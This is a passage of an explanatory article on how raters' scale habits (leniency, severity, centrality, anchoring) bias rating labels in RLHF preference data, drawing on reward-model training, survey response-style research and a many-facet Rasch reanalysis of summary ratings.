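# Rater-specific bias in rating-scale labels for preference data

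## How a rater's habits enter a training label

Rater-specific bias is the part of a label that depends on who gave it rather than on what was labelled. A teacher who marks generously has this bias, and so does a judge who never awards top marks. It also affects people who score the answers of AI systems, and it enters the training data when developers train new models on those scores.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes several responses to a prompt. Raters, who may be people or other language models, rate the responses or choose the better of two, and their judgments make up the preference data. Developers use these data to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model scores far more text than the raters read, so a consistent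 error in their labels can affect many responses they never saw.

### Scores, choices and the reward model

Preference data come in two formats, ratings and comparisons. To give a rating, a rater reads a response and scores it on a scale, such as 1 to 7. To make a comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and may also say by how much. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the choice between these formats as the largest decision in collecting preference data. Developers usually train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information.

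Ratings lead to regression training. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, s for the rater's score and r(x, y) for the output of the reward model. Training then reduces the squared error, averaged over all rated responses:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model with squared error on NVIDIA's public dataset of the same name. Raters scored each of the dataset's roughly 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and the model was trained to predict all five scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) also used squared error, after rescaling ratings from 1–7 to 0–1. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average score that similar responses received. If raters score a certain kind of response a point too high, the model's predictions for it will also be a point too high.

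For comparisons, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. The training loss is small when the reward model gives a high chance to the choice that the rater actually made:

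loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is one unit higher than the rejected response's, and 1.31 when it is one unit lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward is therefore meaningful only for comparing responses to the same prompt. Regression avoids this limit because a 3 for one prompt should mean the same as a 3 for any other, but that holds only if the raters who gave the two scores use the scale in the same way.

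Ratings are worth collecting despite this weakness. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained regression and Bradley–Terry reward models on the same responses. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% and plain Bradley–Terry training reached 91.5%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison over a pool of base models and found regression ahead by a large margin. Bradley–Terry training can also use ratings. One recipe that Lambert describes pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, so any rater habit that distorts the scores also distorts the pairs.

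### A simple model of a rating

On a 1–7 scale, the simplest useful model of a rating is a straight line with some noise:

score = 4 + slope × (quality − 4) + offset + noise, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 7

Quality is what the label is supposed to measure, expressed on the label's scale. The offset is a constant amount by which a rater scores everything higher or lower than other raters do. Lenient raters have a positive offset and severe raters a negative one.

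The slope is how far the score moves when quality changes by one unit. A small slope produces centrality, the habit of using the middle categories and avoiding the ends. A rater with a slope of 0.4 and no offset gives the worst possible response, of quality 1, a score of 2.8, which rounds to 3, and the best, of quality 7, a score of 5.2, which rounds to 5. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) illustrates centrality with the same pattern, a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Extremity, the opposite habit, corresponds to a slope above 1.

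A threshold is the quality level at which a rater moves from one category to the next. In the formula, rounding sets the thresholds, so a rater switches from 3 to 4 when the unrounded score passes 3.5. An offset shifts all of a rater's thresholds together, while a small slope spreads them out, so each middle category covers a wider range of quality. Real thresholds may be unevenly spaced. For example, a rater may give 6s freely but almost never give a 7. Richer models, such as the many-facet Rasch model, can therefore estimate a separate set of thresholds for each rater.

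Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen item or number on the present rating. It adds an offset to a rater's scores that changes with what the rater has just seen, so the same rater would score the same response differently ten minutes later, after reading something else. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes such changes during labelling from raters' stable characteristics, and raises the possibility that the changes, too, persist through reward modelling. A correction that estimates one offset per rater will miss these changes.

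The size of a rater's offset depends on which level of quality counts as zero. The formula above measures quality from the middle of the scale. If we measure it from zero instead, the score is 0.4 × quality + 1.4 for a rater with slope 0.4 and offset −1, and quality + 1 for a rater with slope 1 and offset +1. Someone comparing only the constants, 1.4 and 1, would think the first rater was more lenient, when that rater is the severe one. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits the same kind of line to scores from 0 to 100, with a reward model's prediction in place of quality, so its offset is the score that a rater gives to a response with a predicted reward of zero.

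This model assumes that raters judge the same quality and differ only in how they report it. If one rater values brevity more than others do, that is a real difference in preference rather than miscalibration, but the model can only treat it as noise. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, object to the assumption of linearity. They argue that people's scale habits are usually far more complicated than a shift and a stretch, and that corrections based on those two numbers often perform poorly as a result.

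### Two raters, two responses

Suppose response A has quality 3, response B has quality 4, and the ratings contain no noise. One rater is lenient, and another is both severe and central.

| Rater | Score for A (quality 3) | Score for B (quality 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (slope 1, offset +1) | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 |
| Severe and central (slope 0.4, offset −1) | 4 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.6, rounded to 3 | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 |

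Without the raters' offsets, response A would score 3 and response B would score 4. If the lenient rater, who adds a point, scores A and the severe rater, who subtracts a point, scores B, the dataset records a 4 for A and a 3 for B. Regression on these scores will train the reward model toward the wrong order. So will Bradley–Terry training if a developer turns the scores into pairs, because A will be entered as the chosen response.

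When the severe rater scores both responses, the offset lowers the two scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The slope shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.4, and rounding removes the rest, so both responses get a 3. Correcting the offset turns these scores into two 4s, which is still a tie. Knowing the slope would not help either, because this rater gives a 3 to every quality from 2.75 to 5.25. Regression treats the tie as evidence that A and B are equally good. Bradley–Terry training loses the example because its loss function cannot use ties. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues removed pairs that raters had called equal.

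Offsets do harm when someone pools or compares scores from different raters, while centrality does harm even within one rater's scores. Raj also shows that a straight line with a positive slope preserves the order of responses. So offset and slope alone cannot reverse a single rater's ranking, and they erase part of it only when scores are rounded. A finer scale would keep A at 2.6 and B at 3, in the right order, but regression on those scores would still learn a gap less than half its true size.

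Having both raters score both responses helps a good deal. A then averages 3.5 and B averages 4. Each rater's offset enters both averages, so B correctly ranks above A, although the central rater has cut the gap in half.

### Why raters must share items or get them at random

Removing a rater's offset requires knowing how large it is, and that rater's scores alone are not enough to tell. If they average 3, the rater may be severe or may have read poor responses.

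*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) works out when scores can distinguish a harsh rater from one who scored worse items. It starts from a model that Ronald Fisher used for crop trials, in which a score is the item's value plus the rater's bias plus noise, so each rater has an offset but no slope. Adding 10 to every item's value and subtracting 10 from every rater's bias leaves the predicted scores unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because a convention, such as requiring the biases to sum to zero, removes it. But if the raters form two groups and no item has scores from both, the same shift can be made in each group separately, and no convention can determine whether one group is harsher or had worse items.

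The ratings can be drawn as a graph, with a line between each rater and every item that rater scored. MacKay and colleagues prove that the items' values and the raters' biases have a unique solution only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path leads from any rater to any other. Two raters don't need to have scored the same item if a chain of other raters and items links them. Giving every rater the same small calibration set would also connect the graph.

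When raters overlap on items, estimating their biases can reduce error substantially. MacKay and colleagues simulated 3,000 items rated on a 0–100 scale by 15 raters whose biases had a standard deviation of 15 points. With two raters per item, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points. Estimating the biases reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three raters per item, while plain averaging needed more than six raters per item to reach that level. The simulated raters differed only in offset and random error, which suited the method. The gain would probably be smaller for real raters with different slopes and uneven thresholds.

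Rating data can easily become disconnected when some of the data are left out. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for doctors. The full data were connected, but the data from only the eighth and ninth sittings split into 19 separate subsets. The data from the first and ninth sittings together remained connected.

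Raters in preference datasets often have few responses in common. The original HelpSteer used one rater per response, so its raters had no overlap. HelpSteer2 used at least three, but it spread the work over about 1,000 raters, and Wang and colleagues note that individual raters rarely scored the same sets of responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that several ratings per response are not enough to link all the raters if one group scores items that nobody outside the group sees. In HelpSteer2, each rater scored both responses to a prompt in turn, so a rater's stable offset cancels within the pair, but not between prompts.

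Random assignment can replace overlap. If chance alone decides who rates what, every rater's items have the same expected quality, and a difference between two raters' averages reflects their habits plus luck. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* uses this reasoning to justify joining separate groups. For items that were not randomly assigned, Linacre suggests in *Subset reconnection* assuming that the groups of raters are equally severe on average. This makes the scores comparable by ruling out any average difference in severity between the groups. Without random assignment, the common practice of shifting every rater's scores to the same mean carries a similar risk, because it penalises whoever received the better items.

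Differences in the quality of the responses raters happen to be assigned take many ratings to average out. Helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27 points, so the average quality of 25 randomly assigned responses will typically differ from the overall average by about a quarter of a point, and that of 100 responses by about an eighth. When each rater has scored few responses, correcting for rater bias can be worse than leaving the scores alone. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, as finding reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful". The standard precaution is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average rater.

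Wang and Shah also examine whether random assignment helps when each rater scores only one item. They prove that no fixed rule, such as "the higher score wins", can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scale habits, but that a partly random rule can. This rule picks the item with the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. With the two raters above, if the lenient rater gets A, the worse response, the unrounded scores are 4 for A and 3 for B, a gap of 1. If the lenient rater gets B, they are 5 for B and 2.6 for A, a gap of 2.4. The rule is therefore more likely to pick the higher-scored response when that response is the better one. With one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, it finds the better response 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

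*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later NVIDIA dataset in which over 6,400 raters compared responses and marked how strongly they preferred one, from "slightly better" to "much better". Raters from Scale AI, who handled the general, science and coding prompts, mostly chose a clear winner, while raters from Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, hedged more. The paper suggests that the vendors may train their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier and produced responses closer in quality. Neither explanation fits all the results. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their raters gave firm verdicts, and Scale AI's raters had hedged in HelpSteer2-Preference. One subset had neither shared items nor random assignment across vendors. Having both vendors' raters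 judge some of the same prompts would have helped separate rater habits from prompt difficulty.

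## What questionnaire research shows about response styles

Psychologists and market researchers noticed response styles long before AI developers did. A response style is a tendency to prefer certain scale categories, whatever the question. When questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements, usually on a 5- or 7-point scale, some people agree with nearly everything and others rarely leave the middle. Researchers have tracked these styles in the same people for years, and have long disagreed about whether they do enough damage to be worth correcting.

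### Four styles and how to measure them

*Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) lists eight styles, but most research deals with four. The table shows these four on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with each one's nearest equivalent in the simple rating model above.

| Style | Habit | Effect on scores | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
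| Acquiescent | Prefers 5, 6 and 7 | Raises the average | Positive offset |
| Disacquiescent | Prefers 1, 2 and 3 | Lowers the average | Negative offset |
| Extreme | Prefers 1 and 7 | Widens the spread | Slope above 1 |
| Midpoint | Prefers 4 | Narrows the spread | Slope below 1 |

A response style is hard to tell from an opinion. Someone who agrees with ten statements about the pleasure of buying new products may just like new products. The psychologist Leonard Rorer made this objection in 1965 and concluded that response styles were a myth. Weijters (2006) explains in *Response Styles in Consumer Research* that people who answer the same or related questions consistently may just be expressing the same views.

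Researchers can separate response style from opinion by using many unrelated statements, because nobody's real opinions should lead them to agree with almost all of fifty such statements. Greenleaf (1992) proposed in *Measuring Extreme Response Style* that a count of extreme answers is most accurate when the items are uncorrelated and draw extreme answers equally often.

Weijters drew statements at random from handbooks of published scales and scored people's answers, given on a seven-point scale, for four response styles. The acquiescence score gives three points for a 7, two for a 6 and one for a 5, averaged over all items. The disacquiescence score gives three points for a 1, two for a 2 and one for a 3, averaged the same way. A person's average answer therefore equals 4 plus acquiescence minus disacquiescence. In Weijters's first sample, acquiescence averaged 0.87 and disacquiescence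 0.59, so the average answer was 4.28, slightly toward agreement. The extreme score is the share of answers that are 1 or 7, and the midpoint score is the share that are 4.

Other methods need no extra questions but are less trustworthy. Researchers can pair a statement with its reverse and count how often someone agrees with both, though people may do so because they misread the reversed statement. Researchers can also count extreme answers and agreement in the survey's own questions. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a comparison in which these counts correlated moderately to strongly with the unrelated-item measure for extreme style, but only weakly for acquiescence.

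### How long a style lasts

Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart. The questionnaires had no items in common, so any consistency between them could not come from remembering an answer or keeping the same opinion about an item. They found an important stable component in all four styles, and demographics explained only a small part of it.

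An earlier analysis in Weijters's thesis used two questionnaires given in different years, the first with 52 items and the second with 112. Of 1,445 members of a Belgian online panel who completed the first, 604 gave usable answers to the second. People's response styles in the first year did not predict who dropped out. Weijters split each questionnaire into three parts, scored every style in each part, and used a statistical model to separate the component of each style that persisted across both years from the component specific to one occasion. The persistent component explained 58% of the variance in extreme style on a given occasion, 57% in midpoint style, 49% in acquiescence and 44% in disacquiescence.

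In *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, Wetzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2016) used data from a German panel study. They drew random sets of items from its question pool and modelled each person's extreme and acquiescent styles as a stable trait plus a part specific to each survey occasion. Averaged across the item sets, the stable trait explained between 49% and 59% of the variance in the styles as measured on each occasion.

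The stable share of response style was therefore about as large over eight years as over one, although the samples and models differ, so the comparison cannot rule out some decline. If raters of AI responses resemble survey respondents, an old estimate of a rater's response style is worth keeping, but it won't account for roughly half of the variation in style on a new occasion.

Styles also shift a little within a single sitting. In a companion article, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) compared nine models of how acquiescence and extreme style behave during a questionnaire. The best model combined a constant style with a carry-over effect, in which a person's style in one part influenced their style in the next.

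### What styles do to correlations and to country comparisons

Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied large, representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. They found that the bias in a scale score depended on how many of its items were reverse-scored and on how far its average lay from the midpoint. Agreeing with everything raises the score on ordinary items and lowers it on reversed ones, so the effects cancel when a scale has equal numbers of each. A preference for the ends of the scale makes a high average higher and a low average lower, but doesn't shift an average at the midpoint in either direction.

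The effects on correlations were large. Baumgartner and Steenkamp measured how conscious people were of health, quality and the environment, and how ethnocentric they were. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report the correlations before and after correction for response styles:

| Pair of attitudes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Health and quality | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Health and environment | 0.33 | 0.15 |
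| Quality and environment | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Health and ethnocentrism | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Quality and ethnocentrism | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Environment and ethnocentrism | 0.15 | 0.01 |

People who care about health, quality or the environment have no obvious reason to be ethnocentric, and correcting for response style nearly eliminates all three correlations with ethnocentrism. The three correlations among health, quality and the environment fall by half or more. Some of that fall could be overcorrection, if the style measure also captured real attitudes.

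A modest offset is enough to produce changes of this size. Suppose two attitudes have a true correlation of ρ, and each person adds the same offset to both scores. If the attitudes have a variance of 1, and the offsets have a variance of v and are unrelated to the attitudes, then:

observed correlation = (ρ + v) / (1 + v)

If the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.6, their variance v is 0.36. A true correlation of 0 then appears as 0.26, and one of 0.20 appears as 0.41. The same can happen in preference data when one rater scores a response on several attributes, as in HelpSteer2. The rater's offset enters every score, so the attributes seem more closely related than they are. Baumgartner and Steenkamp also show that response styles can lower correlations, depending on how the style components correlate with each other.

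Response styles differ between countries as well as between people. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* (Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, 2004) found more acquiescent and extreme answering in Greece, Italy and Spain than in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The ratings also disagreed with national consumer statistics and with people's reports of their own behaviour, which suggests that real differences in attitude do not fully explain the pattern. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research* (De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues, 2008) modelled extreme style in 12,506 consumers from 26 countries. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, four broad cultural dimensions, such as individualism, explained about 59% of the variance between countries.

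Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people who answer in a second language agree less, use the ends of the scale less and choose the midpoint more. A developer who hires raters in several countries, some of them working in a second language, can therefore expect differences in scale use even if everyone judges quality alike. This is another possible reason why the multilingual raters in HelpSteer3-Preference hedged more.

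### The dispute over how much styles matter

Evidence that response styles exist does not establish how much harm they do. Schimmack, Böckenholt and Reisenzein (2002) were sceptical about the problem in ratings of emotion in *Response styles in affect ratings: Making a mountain out of a molehill*.

Plieninger (2016), in *Mountain or Molehill?*, used simulated data to test how much ignoring response styles biases results. The simulated answers depended on both a trait and an acquiescent or extreme response style. Plieninger analysed them without accounting for style and measured the bias in reliability, correlations and scale scores, varying factors such as the number of reverse-keyed items and the correlation between trait and style. The bias was generally very small when trait and style were uncorrelated, especially for extreme style and for acquiescence balanced by reverse-keyed items.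 It could be substantial when they were correlated, and Plieninger (2018), in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, adds that it grew with the strength of the correlation.

The effect of acquiescence on scores depends on how it correlates with the trait being measured. If people with more of the trait also agree more readily, acquiescence raises scores that were already high, and the questionnaire exaggerates the differences between people. If readiness to agree is unrelated to the trait, it raises high and low scores alike and mostly adds noise.

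Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas argued in 2013 that response styles often seriously threaten the validity of research. One of their examples fits Plieninger's harmful case. Earlier studies had found that men and women differed in passive, hands-off leadership. Guy Moors showed that women used both ends of the scale more than men, and that the relation between gender and leadership style was spurious once the analysis accounted for this.

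*How Extreme Is It Anyways?* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such differences are, using questionnaires from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students. The study analysed 1,457 datasets, each consisting of one four-category scale given in one country in one year. For each dataset, it compared a standard model without extreme style against six models that included it. The standard model was never the best. This means that students differ from one another in how readily they use the ends of the scale. The result is not evidence that students everywhere overuse the ends, because there is no neutral amount of extremity to compare them with.

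The same data partly support the sceptics. In about 80% of the datasets, the best model was a tree model, in which a student first decides whether to agree and then how strongly. Extreme style affects only the second decision. In these models, the correlation between extreme style and the trait was close to zero on average. The typical dataset therefore did not meet Plieninger's condition for harm, although the correlations varied and some datasets will have met it.

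Correcting for response styles may also gain little even where the styles are present. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint*, analysed nine questions about confidence in learning, answered by 7,570 students in Germany. They measured extreme style separately, with 60 unrelated items. Before correction, confidence scores correlated 0.17 with extreme style, and all three models brought that close to zero. The correlation between confidence and university grades fell slightly, from 0.56 to between 0.53 and 0.55, although a cleaner measure might be expected to raise it.

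The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Differences in response style are nearly universal, but the serious damage occurs when style is correlated with what is being studied. In preference data, that happens when severe raters receive systematically better or worse responses than lenient raters do. Assigning responses to raters at random prevents this on average.

### Are extreme and midpoint styles opposites?

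The simple rating model uses a single slope for extremity and centrality, so a rater who uses the ends of the scale more must use the middle less. Questionnaire researchers disagree about this assumption. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles* (Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra, 2025) tested whether data can distinguish it from the alternative, that the two are separate habits.

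They worked with a five-category scale and a model in which each style adds weight to certain categories. With all slopes set to 1, the chance of choosing category k is proportional to:

exp((k − 1) × trait + weight × style + c)

Here c sets how popular a category is in general, and each category has its own weight and its own c. If there are two separate styles, each contributes its own weight × style term. The weights are:

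| Account | Style | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite poles | Extreme versus midpoint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate styles | Extreme | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate styles | Midpoint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the simulation's values of c (−2, −1, 0, −1 and −2), a person with an average trait score of 0 and no response style chooses the midpoint 50% of the time and one of the two ends 13% of the time. Under the opposite-poles account, an extreme style of 1 makes all five categories equally likely, so the midpoint falls to 20% and the ends rise to 40%. If the styles are separate, an extreme style of 1 raises the ends to 30%, and the midpoint falls only to 40%, because the style makes the ends more attractive without making the midpoint less attractive.

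Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated data with no response styles, one combined style or two separate styles, for 250 to 1,000 respondents and 10 or 20 items. They then chose between the models using the AIC and the BIC, two standard criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. This usually identified the right model when there were enough respondents and items and the styles were strong enough. The BIC was better for recognising data without styles, while the AIC more reliably detected two separate styles. A researcher with a large dataset can therefore check which account fits instead of assuming one.

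People who often choose the extremes of a scale do not necessarily avoid the midpoint. In Weijters's data, the stable parts of extreme and midpoint style had a correlation of −0.03 after adjusting for demographics. In Zhang and Wang's 60 unrelated items, the correlation was −0.40. Weijters also found a group of respondents who overused the midpoint and both ends, apparently to save effort. Neither a small slope nor a large one fits a rater who gives mostly 1s, 4s and 7s, so describing such a rater requires separate thresholds.

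### Forced-choice questionnaires

One way to avoid scale habits is to remove the scale. In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents see two or more statements together, such as "I keep my desk tidy" and "I enjoy meeting strangers", and choose the one that describes them best. Because there are no rating categories, respondents can't show acquiescent, disacquiescent, extreme or midpoint styles. If the statements are equally flattering, the format also makes it harder to fake a good impression.

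When people choose between paired statements, their answers don't show their overall level on each trait. Suppose Ana's true tidiness is 6 and her sociability is 5, while Ben's are 3 and 2. Each is one point tidier than sociable, so over ten pairs both might choose the tidy statement six times and the sociable one four times. Traditional scoring gives a point to the trait behind each chosen statement, so both receive 6 for tidiness and 4 for sociability. The scores correctly show that each is more tidy than sociable, but not that Ana is far tidier than Ben.

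Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they show only how a person's traits compare with each other. Everyone's scores have the same total, which also distorts correlations. With two traits, raising one score lowers the other by the same amount, so the scores correlate at exactly −1 however the traits are actually related. With five traits whose scores have equal variance, the average correlation between them must be −0.25.

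Better design can recover some of the lost level. A choice between "I keep my desk tidy" and "I enjoy meeting strangers" depends on tidiness minus sociability. Replacing the second statement with "I avoid strangers" makes the choice depend on tidiness plus sociability, because avoiding strangers indicates low sociability. A statistical model that uses both kinds of pair can estimate the two traits separately and tell Ana from Ben. But it needs statements that point in opposite directions, and "I avoid strangers" is less flattering than "I keep my desk tidy", so that pair protects less well against faking.

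A personality test that uses comparisons loses the person's overall level, which an employer may want to know. Comparing AI responses removes the rater's offset, which is an advantage because preference data is meant to measure the responses rather than the rater. But it also loses the overall quality of the responses to a prompt, since a rater can make the same choice between two excellent answers as between two terrible ones. Similarly, a Bradley–Terry reward can shift by a constant for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences.

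Changing the answer format without using forced choice has had mixed results. In tests described in Plieninger's thesis, only one version of a drag-and-drop format had an advantage over an ordinary scale, and the advantage was small. Henninger and Plieninger (2020) note in *Different styles, different times* that alternative formats have sometimes increased response styles.

### From describing oneself to judging AI responses

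The respondents in all these studies described themselves, whereas raters judge AI responses. Extreme and midpoint styles probably carry over best, since both are habits of using categories and the categories look much the same in either task. The effects of design choices may also carry over. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite experiments in which labelling every category, rather than only the ends, reduced extreme answering but increased net agreement.

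Acquiescence has no exact counterpart in helpfulness ratings, because a rater who scores helpfulness from 1 to 7 is not agreeing with a statement. The closest equivalent is leniency, which may come from low standards or from reluctance to criticise. Questionnaires usually guard against acquiescence with reverse-keyed items, and Plieninger's reassuring results for acquiescence relied partly on them. A helpfulness scale runs in one direction only, so leniency raises every score.

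In preference data, several raters can score the same AI response, so a severity model can estimate each rater's offset directly. This isn't possible with self-descriptions, because only the respondent can report their own experience. Researchers therefore need dozens of unrelated questions to separate a respondent's style from their character.

Raters may be less consistent within a session than survey respondents are. Weijters compared several datasets and found the strongest carry-over from one part of a questionnaire to the next where people rated objects on three dimensions with ten-point scales. That task is much closer to scoring AI responses than rating agreement with statements is. Weijters suggested anchoring as the cause, because people compare each object with those they have just rated. However, Weijters proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and only one dataset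 showed the pattern so clearly.

Nor should a developer correct raters' scores for AI responses using response styles measured by a personality questionnaire. Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that differences between nationalities changed with the format of the questions. If wording and scale type can alter such differences, a change of task may alter them more. A calibration set in the same format as the actual rating task is safer.

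*What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (Seitz, Spengler and Meiser, 2025) distinguishes stable response styles from response sets, which are biases that arise from a situation, such as job applicants presenting themselves too favourably. Raters also have jobs to protect, so a rater whose employer flags unusual scores has a reason to stay near the middle. The resulting labels would look like those of a person with a midpoint style, but the pattern could disappear as soon as the employer changed the rule.

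## Fifteen raters of machine-written summaries

OpenAI has published a set of ratings large enough to show how correcting for rater severity changes scores of AI writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used raters' comparisons to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' news summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made direct comparison difficult, so raters scored each summary from 1 to 7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed these scores with the many-facet Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing for separating the quality of a piece of work from the severity of its marker. After the correction, two models that had trailed in the raw averages ranked above all the others.

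### What the scores look like

Each record in the public dataset, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), holds a rater's ID and that rater's four scores for one summary, according to the dataset's documentation. The scores are for coverage of the important information, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 "ratings" in the reanalysis are such records, so they contain about 25,000 scores. The records come from 15 raters and cover 19 systems. Seventeen of the systems are language models that differ in size, training or sampling settings. The other two are the human-written highlights from the news sites and "lead-3", which copies the first three sentences of the article.

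Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report 639 articles and write that most raters evaluated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. That cannot be true of most articles, because there are only 6,312 records. Covering all 639 articles completely would take at least 12,141 records, and 6,312 can completely cover at most 315. Different systems may therefore have had rather different mixes of raters.

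Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters. On these, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

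| Scale | Weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Content coverage | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores. Most raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence, and seldom used the lower end of the scale. When nearly everything gets a 7, even randomly paired scores are close together, so kappa can be low even when raters usually give the same score.

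Skew is only part of the explanation. For accuracy, two raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time and were within one point 77.4% of the time, with an average gap of 0.74 points. The remaining 22.6% of pairs must have differed by almost three points on average. One possible cause is the scoring guide, which allows at most a 5 for accuracy if the summary contains anything not in the article. When one rater notices a small invention and another misses it, the first gives a 5 or less and the second may give a 7. Correcting for severity cannot remove that kind of disagreement, because the raters differ in what they noticed, not in how they use the scale.

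### The many-facet Rasch model

The model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, describes how likely a rater is to give one score rather than the score just below it. For a score of k, it sets:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

Quality is the property of the summary that the analyst wants to know. Difficulty is a property of the scale, so coverage has a higher difficulty than coherence if high scores are harder to get for coverage. Severity is the rater's offset with its sign reversed, so harsh raters have positive values. The last term is a threshold, the extra difficulty of getting a score of k rather than k − 1. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated a separate set for each rater. All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds. When quality exceeds the sum of the other three terms by one logit, the higher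 of two neighbouring scores is 2.7 times as likely as the lower.

The model sums the right-hand side over the steps from 2 to k and takes the exponential of that sum. The chance of score k is this exponential divided by the total of the exponentials for all seven scores. A score of 1 involves no steps, so its sum is zero.

Suppose a summary has quality 1, the scale has difficulty 0, and the six thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A mild rater has severity −1 and a severe rater has severity +1. For the step from 5 to 6, the mild rater's sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a 6 is 1.6 times as likely as a 5. The severe rater's sum is −1.5, which makes a 6 less than a quarter as likely as a 5. All the steps together give these chances:

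| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | <1% | <1% | <1% | 6% | 26% | 42% | 26% | 5.9 |
| Severe | <1% | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | <1% | 4.0 |

The same summary scores almost two points lower with the severe rater. Fitting the model works backwards from the observed scores to find the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make those scores most likely. A 4 from a rater who has been severe therefore indicates a better summary than a 4 from a mild one.

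### Do central raters have narrow or wide thresholds?

The model has no slope, so centrality has to appear in the thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves about how it appears. They write that raters who avoid high or low categories have "compressed inner thresholds", with smaller spacing, but a few lines later they measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds and interpret a larger value as more centrality.

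Suppose three raters all have severity 0. One has the thresholds from the example above, one has thresholds half as far apart, and one has thresholds twice as far apart.

| Thresholds | Standard deviation | Chance of a 4 for an average summary (quality 0) | Chance of a 7 for an excellent summary (quality 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 to 1.25, in steps of 0.5 | 0.9 | 29% | 84% |
| −2.5 to 2.5, in steps of 1 | 1.7 | 40% | 57% |
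| −5 to 5, in steps of 2 | 3.4 | 56% | 6% |

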